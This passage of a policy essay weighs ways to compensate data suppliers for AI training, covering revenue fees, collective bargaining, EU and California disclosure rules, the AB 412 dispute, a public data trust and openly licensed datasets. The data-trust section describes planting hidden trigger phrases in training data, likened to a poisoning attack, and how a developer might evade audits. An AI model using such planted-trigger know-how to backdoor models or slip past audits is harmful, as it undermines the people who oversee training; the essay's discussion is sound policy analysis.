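Both methods should raise about €40 million for suppliers. But the equal bill is twice the small developer's revenue, so that developer will close or never start, and suppliers will receive only €20 million. In this example, the revenue fee is better for both suppliers and the small developer.

Under a revenue fee, a company that gives its model away, or adds it to a search engine funded by advertising, might owe almost nothing because it reports almost no revenue from the model. A high rate would also hurt newcomers, which often have low profit margins. With a fee of 5 percent of revenue, a developer with a 30 percent margin would still make a profit, but one with a 3 percent margin would lose money. The rate also wouldn't depend on what a developer trained on, so if Tarn trained only on building rules, it would pay the same rate as a company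 that had trained on every novel in print.

Individual authors might not get much, either. If €40 million were shared equally among ten million registered works, each would earn €4 a year. Sharing it according to use would be fairer but harder, because nobody can reliably measure how much a particular book contributed to a model's answer.

### Bargaining as a group

Suppliers could also negotiate together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and online communities pool their data and appoint organisations to negotiate for them over pay, reporting, and what developers may use the data for.

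Vincent and colleagues argue that competition pushes the price of information towards zero, because others can copy it for almost nothing once someone has produced it. Producers have relied on copyright, secrecy or public funding to earn a return. They argue that AI weakens copyright protection, because a model can extract the useful facts from an article without repeating its wording. More of the value then goes to companies with enough capital to act on those facts. In the extreme case, which the paper calls a "capital singularity", very few owners end up with most of the economy's money and information. Vincent and colleagues offer this as a warning and don't estimate how likely it is.

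Data suppliers have a practical reason to bargain together whether or not that scenario occurs. The 20 newspapers in the earlier example would get at most €20 million from Google if they negotiated separately, but they could ask for up to €100 million if all 20 could withdraw at once.

But an agreement among competitors on what to charge is normally illegal price-fixing, even if the buyer is far bigger than they are. Vincent and colleagues expect this to make suppliers hesitate, and ask the American competition authorities to publish a safe harbour, meaning conditions under which groups would know they weren't breaking the law. They also suggest that US states could shelter some groups, because federal antitrust law exempts certain arrangements that a state authorises and supervises.

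Music licensing provides a precedent. ASCAP and BMI, two American organisations, license millions of songs to radio stations and bars on behalf of competing songwriters. Since 1941 they have operated under court orders that settled antitrust cases. They have to offer a licence to anyone who applies, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. A group of newspapers could accept similar conditions, which would stop it from selling only to the highest bidder or shutting out a developer it disliked.

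Collective bargaining could still make the dilemma worse. One newspaper might sell Tarn its archive for a few thousand euros, whereas a national group of newspapers might charge every buyer a single price set with Google in mind. Vincent and colleagues mention a promising alternative in which suppliers let everyone use their data except the market leaders, who would have to negotiate. This is one of the few proposals that would help both suppliers and newcomers, provided that the leaders can't get the data through a smaller company.

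A group's leverage is also limited because developers already have the articles published before it formed and can often use other sources or synthetic data instead. A group of newspapers would have the most leverage over future news, because models cannot report events that have not happened yet.

### What developers have to disclose

Suppliers can't bargain over copying they don't know about. The EU and California both require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires a list of individual works.

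| | EU training-data summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models offered in the EU | Generative AI systems offered to Californians, if released or substantially changed since 2022 |
| Sources | Large datasets by name, and the web domains that supplied the most content | The sources or owners of the datasets, in summary |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, with ranges allowed |
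| Copyright | How the developer respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected, bought or licensed material |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it, and from which models | Whether the developer used it |

The EU's template asks for the top 10 percent of the domains a developer scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, and this keeps the cost down for a company like Tarn. But a large developer that scraped 50 million domains should name 5 million. The leading developers' short summaries have no room for such a list, so it would have to be in a separate file.

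The domain list would help the owner of a large news site more than an author whose story appeared on someone else's site. AB 2013 helps the author even less, because a developer can comply by stating that its data includes copyrighted material, which most people already assume. xAI still sued California over the law at the end of 2025, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

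The public learns little from either law about how a developer shapes what its model says. A reader can learn that OpenAI trains on some of its users' chats, but not what instructions OpenAI gives the models that grade answers. A company could therefore slant its grading heavily and still complete the form correctly.

### The dispute over AB 412

Another California bill, AB 412, would go further and require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they trained on. It stalled in 2025, and legislators took it up again in 2026.

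EFF's letter of opposition (2026) argues that the cost of complying with the bill would entrench the largest companies. Techdirt republished a fuller version. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works. Companies can register computer code without making it public, so a developer may have no way to recognise registered code. A poem on a forum may not show who wrote it or whether it is registered. Large developers would hire lawyers and compliance staff, but the bill would also cover hobbyists who adapt open-weight models and could not do the same. It exempts universities and government bodies, but not other non-commercial projects. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) also warned that start-ups might lack the resources to comply.

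The bill's supporters answer that creative workers need leverage over big technology companies. An illustrator who doesn't know whether a developer copied her drawings can't ask for payment or judge whether to sue. EFF replies that copyright owners have had no trouble suing. That is true of large publishers but much less true of an illustrator, who would have to pay a lawyer before finding out whether she had a case.

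EFF is probably right that the bill would burden small developers most, but that doesn't mean large ones want it. BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, also called it unworkable. A company can oppose a requirement that would hurt its rivals more, especially if the information it had to disclose could be used against it in court.

A law could address both sides' concerns with less effort by letting owners submit their work and requiring developers above a certain size to report whether they found it in their datasets. Checking trillions of tokens against an unreadable register is close to impossible, but a developer that keeps good records, as Reflection does, can routinely search a dataset for a particular text or web address. Under such a law, Tarn would not have to give anyone a list, and the illustrator would learn from the companies most able to pay her whether they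 had found her work.

### A public data trust

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a national trust, run by a board on the public's behalf. It would copy the web, clean and document the data, and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. That revenue would fund support for artists and others whose work the models use or replace. The trust would also collect ratings from paid workers and could acquire user records from companies such as Google, either with users' permission or by government order. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, had suggested looser measures, such as requiring developers to contribute good data to the public and giving people who supply fine-tuning data a share in ownership.

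A trust of this kind would ease the dilemma over payment. A newcomer would get clean data without negotiating thousands of contracts, and would pay little until it earned something. But the trust could only charge developers if they couldn't simply scrape the same pages themselves. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible. They would instead have developers commit to using only the trust's data, either because the law required it or to earn a certificate like a Fair Trade label. The trust would then check in three steps:

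1. It hides secret phrases in the data, each paired with a fixed response. A model that gives those responses has probably trained on the trust's data.
2. The developer saves copies of the model throughout training. The trust picks some stretches, repeats the training with the data the developer says it used, and checks that the parameters come out nearly the same.
3. The company that hosts the finished model confirms that it is the one the trust inspected.

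Planting the hidden phrases is a benign version of the poisoning attack that Souly and colleagues tested, so it should be easy to do. But a developer's filters might remove the phrases, and further training on other data might weaken their effect. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether any method would meet all their requirements.

The second step is a trade-off between cost and certainty. If a developer used outside data in a share c of the stretches, and the trust repeats n stretches chosen at random, its chance of catching the developer is

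$$1 - (1-c)^n$$

If the trust repeats 20 of 1,000 stretches of training, at 2 percent of the original training cost, it has an 88 percent chance of catching a developer that cheated in 100 of the 1,000 stretches. The chance falls to 18 percent if the developer cheated in only 10. Small, carefully chosen datasets can change a model substantially, so the cheating that matters most could be the hardest to find. The calculation also assumes that repeating a stretch always exposes any cheating in it, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has proved such checks secure.

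They also warned that the trust would lose bargaining power as models learned to write good training data, and models have quickly learned to do so. Developers can now train on an open-weight model's outputs instead of some web pages. A trust founded today would have to regulate synthetic data too, or most of its customers could avoid the trust.

Central control is also a risk because the trust would decide what to filter out for every commercial developer, so one bad decision would affect all their models. A government could also press it to remove inconvenient facts. Chan and colleagues want the trust to have the independence of a central bank and to fund itself partly from royalties. A public board would be more accountable than a company's staff, but today a user who distrusts one developer's choices can try another model.

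### Open datasets and public models

Researchers have also built public datasets that need neither a trust nor a licence fee. These datasets contain works whose copyright has expired or whose owners allow anyone to reuse them.

| Dataset | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (2025) | 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources | Research papers, code, government documents, old books |
| Common Corpus (2024) | About 2 trillion tokens | Old books and newspapers, government documents, code, science |
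| Institutional Books (2025) | 242 billion tokens | About 983,000 public-domain books from Harvard's library |

Common Corpus has about a seventh as many tokens as the unique text behind Beam. Libraries could add many more. The Harvard collection has more than three times as many tokens as the half million books in Anthropic's settlement, using the earlier estimate of those books' length. Google had already scanned Harvard's books for its book search, so Harvard could reuse the scans without cutting up any volumes. Most of the books are old, however, with outdated science, law and spelling.

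Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, tested whether such text is good enough by training a 7-billion-parameter model called Comma on it. They compared Comma with Meta's first Llama model, which was the same size and was trained on the same number of tokens, about a trillion, but mostly from web pages and books whose owners had not given permission.

| Test | Comma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
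| MMLU exam | 42% | 35% |
| HumanEval, short programming tasks | 37% | 20% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how an everyday scene continues | 63% | 76% |

Comma did better than Llama on exams and programming, and worse on everyday situations. Its training data is rich in papers and code but has few blogs, stories and conversations, which people seldom publish under an open licence. The comparison favours Comma, because Llama dates from early 2023 and developers had learned a lot about choosing data since then. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens and scores far higher. The Comma team had to repeat many of its sources several times to reach one trillion tokens, so there isn't enough openly licensed text for anyone to train on as much as Alibaba did.

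The Swiss public consortium took a middle course with its model, Apertus, using much unlicensed web text but removing pages from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. It applied those opt-outs to old crawls as well, so it also removed pages copied before the sites opted out. The consortium's two universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages, with about 40 percent of the tokens not in English.

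The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5 percent on six tests of general language understanding before post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 67.3 percent at the same size, and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5 averaged 69.8 percent. Apertus was further behind in mathematics and coding, and both rival models were already about a year old when it was released. A public body can therefore train a respectable model while honouring opt-outs, but Apertus does not come close to the leading developers' models. Apertus's weaker post-training data and smaller computing budget probably explain more of that gap than the web pages left out because of opt-outs do.

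Free datasets also help companies that don't need the help. Google can download the Common Pile as easily as Tarn can, and has far more computing power to train on it. Vincent and colleagues make this objection to open data in general, arguing that public information most benefits whoever has the capital to exploit it. Open datasets therefore probably won't close the gap with the leaders, but they can still be useful to Tarn. Another two trillion tokens would add little to Google's enormous collection, while Tarn could use them to train a small model that no publisher is likely to sue over.

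Tarn would probably do better to start from Apertus, whose licence allows commercial use and whose makers have documented the training data. It could then add building regulations, which are free to reuse in many countries. No public dataset can include the paywalled technical standards without permission, but to help companies like Tarn, a government could buy the rights once and publish the standards for everyone.
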